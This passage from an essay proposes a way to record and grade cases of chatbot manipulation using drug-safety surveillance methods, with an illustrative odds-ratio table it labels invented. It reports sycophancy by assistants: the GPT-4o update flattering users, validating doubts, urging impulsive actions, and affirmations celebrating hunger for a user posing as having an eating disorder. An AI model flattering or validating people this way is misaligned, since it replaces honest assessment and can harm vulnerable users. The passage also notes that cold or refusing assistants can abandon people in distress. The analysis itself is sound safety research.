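A taxonomy would need more than one evidence grade for each case of emergent manipulation, because each case involves at least three links: from the training to the behaviour, from the behaviour to the user's beliefs or decisions, and from those to the harm. Evidence may be strong for one link and absent for the next, and a single grade would hide that difference.

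Several people have proposed something similar for AI. *Digital Adverse Events* applies that term to unintended negative outcomes "temporally associated" with using a digital system, particularly a chatbot, so a clinician can report a case before anyone knows the cause. It rejects the label "AI-induced psychosis" because the label implies a cause that the evidence doesn't support. It sorts events by the kind of problem, presumed mechanism, severity, user vulnerability and features of the system. These categories cover much of the table at the start of this section but omit exposure and the strength of the evidence.

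Others have argued for collecting reports. A review of chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times (2025) identified no systematic monitoring. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) found that press coverage concentrates on severe outcomes, especially suicides among young people, and can't establish causes. The paper calls for structured safety surveillance, and Stanford researchers who studied delusional spirals want reporting requirements.

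Reporting will miss many cases even if it becomes mandatory. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) compares language-model tools in health care with approved medicines, for which voluntary reporting by clinicians already leaves gaps and delays warnings. Clinicians at least know which medicine a patient took, but few will think to ask about chatbot use.

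### Comparing two versions of an assistant

Once drug-safety analysts have enough reports, they look for drugs that are reported with a particular problem more often than expected. The same calculation works for two versions of an assistant. The figures here are invented.

| | Reports of reinforced delusions | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| Old version | c = 20 | d = 1,980 |

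The reporting odds ratio is:

ad ÷ bc = (30 × 1,980) ÷ (970 × 20) ≈ 3.06

Among people who reported something, the odds that it was a reinforced delusion were about three times as high for the new version. The 95% confidence interval allows for chance:

e^(ln 3.06 ± 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/20 + 1/1,980)) ≈ 1.73 to 5.42

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for calling such a result a signal, which requires at least three reports and an interval wholly above 1. This result easily meets both conditions. The company should investigate, but it doesn't yet know whether the new version harms more people.

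Suppose a newspaper ran a story about chatbot delusions just after the release, and half of the 30 reports came from people who would not otherwise have filed one. Without those 15 reports, the ratio is 1.53, with an interval from 0.78 to 3.00, and there is no longer a signal. Drug-safety analysts call this effect of publicity on reporting notoriety bias.

The table also omits the number of users. If 30 million people used the new version and 10 million used the old one, reports of delusions fell from two per million users to one. In that case, the ratio is high because other complaints fell even further.

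That last problem is especially awkward for flattery, because people seldom complain about an assistant that tells them they are right. Suppose both versions have the same number of users and each draws 20 reports of delusions, but the new one pleases people more, so other complaints drop from 1,980 to 990. The ratio is 2, with an interval from 1.07 to 3.73. This counts as a signal, although the number of reported delusions hasn't changed.

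For reasons like these, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the method to compare drugs directly, and suggest first comparing a drug with the whole database. Comparing two versions of one assistant is somewhat fairer than comparing two drugs, because the versions share many users and a complaints form. But one version usually follows the other, so publicity and trends in how people use the assistant may change between them.

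When a signal appears, investigators should read the reports, remove duplicates, obtain the logs and send the same messages to both versions of the assistant. The absence of a signal is even weaker evidence, because a user whom the assistant has convinced of a great discovery has no reason to report a problem.

Cutroneo and colleagues also think reports work best for rare events that drugs often cause, and less well for common ones such as heart disease. For chatbots, researchers could similarly use reports to study sudden delusions, and surveys or comparison groups to study loneliness and bad financial decisions, which have many other causes.

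### The GPT-4o update as a complete record

This record uses the nine fields from the start of the section, with the decisions under "Source". The grades are the adapted drug-safety grades.

| Field | What the public evidence supports | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Training effect, with no known adversary. OpenAI added user ratings to the reward, had no test for sycophancy and launched despite some testers' doubts | How much each change contributed, and the weights of the reward signals |
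| Behaviour | Flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions | How often |
| Process harm | Probable, where praise or agreement took the place of an honest assessment | The share of conversations affected |
| Outcome harm | OpenAI accepts that sycophantic conversations can cause distress | How many people came to harm, and how badly |
| Pattern | A shift in the model's default personality, so it ran across users | How it developed over long conversations |
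| User's situation | OpenAI was concerned about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour | Which users were most affected |
| Product version | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. New system prompt late on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | The exact build, and who received it when |
| Exposure | At most about 500 million weekly users, for roughly five days | How many of them used this version |
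| Causal evidence | Training to behaviour: probable. Behaviour to decisions: conditional. Decisions to harm: conditional | Whether OpenAI's logs could settle the last two |

The "probable" grade for the first link rests on OpenAI's own early assessment and on the rollback, after which OpenAI described the answers as more balanced. The rollback removed the whole update at once, so it does not show which part was responsible.

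OpenAI has or could get much of the information in the right-hand column. It has the weights and presumably knows how many people used the model. If it kept the conversations, it could run a classifier over a sample to estimate how often the model flattered users. Outcomes are harder to measure, because a user who quit a job on the model's advice may never have mentioned it to the model again.

A well-known example shows why the behaviour and outcome fields should be separate. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, described welcoming hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. ChatGPT supplied some that celebrated hunger. This is good evidence for the behaviour field but not for outcome harm, since the user was only pretending. Anyone recording it in a database with a single "harm" field would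 have to overstate the case or leave it out.

### Private conversations

A taxonomy that depends on long stretches of conversation needs chat logs more than one that records single replies, but those logs contain things people haven't told their families. Drug safety has a milder form of this privacy problem. The US drug regulator publishes the structured fields of its reports but withholds the written case histories, which researchers may have to obtain through a freedom of information request.

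Here too, the nine fields could be public, with the situation described in general terms, while the logs stay private. Ezell and colleagues likewise separate what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep for investigators who request it, such as activity logs and system documentation. Language models can help read the logs, as they did in the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations.

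This leaves two problems. The company would hold most of the evidence about its own product, so investigators would need the power to demand it. Someone would also have to store intimate conversations for longer than users might like, and a thief could steal them. A fixed deletion date would limit the second problem, but some cases would come to light only after the conversations had been deleted.

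### Coders who disagree

CSET left psychological harm out of its fields partly because annotators couldn't agree on it, and the human raters of the delusional spirals agreed only moderately. Adding more fields might lead to more disagreement among annotators.

Separate labels for what the assistant said, whether it bypassed the user's judgement, and what happened next would at least show where coders disagree. Suppose three coders read a conversation about a business plan. All three agree that the assistant called the plan brilliant, two think this bypassed the user's judgement, and none can tell what happened next. If the only label were "manipulation", the database would record a two-to-one vote but not the coders' agreement about what the assistant said. It would be better to keep each coder's answer than to publish only the majority's.

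Drug assessors disagree too, particularly when information is missing, and Manjhi and colleagues report that none of their methods has become a universal standard. People still use the grades because a rough grade with stated reasons is more useful than no grade. Coders comparing versions of a model should also not know which version they are reading, because a coder who has heard that the new one flatters people is more likely to find flattery in it.

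### When persuasion starts to look like an injury

The most serious objection is that a database of manipulation will also include legitimate persuasion. Assistants persuade people constantly, often to their benefit, and some people will complain because they regret being persuaded by a fair argument. Researchers also still have to choose a baseline for what the person would have believed without the assistant's influence.

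Separate fields for process harm and outcome harm let an analyst record the loss from fair mortgage advice that turned out badly as an outcome harm with no process harm. The analyst can justify the entry by comparing changed facts with changed hopes, and others can check that reasoning.

A company might still respond to such a database by making its assistant colder to prevent flattery, which Xu and colleagues think would be a mistake. Companion systems have helped isolated people, including some students with suicidal thoughts who had nobody else to talk to, and users who lose a warm assistant may move to one with fewer safeguards. The behaviour field should therefore also accept coldness and refusal, so that a company can't improve its record by abandoning people in distress.

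Some cases will stay disputed. A user who asks for a pep talk before an exam has consented to praise, and the praise probably does no harm. A user who asks for one every night for a year, about an invention that can't work, has consented to each conversation in the same way. The pattern field would record the difference, but someone would still have to decide when the encouragement became a process harm, and reasonable people will disagree about that.
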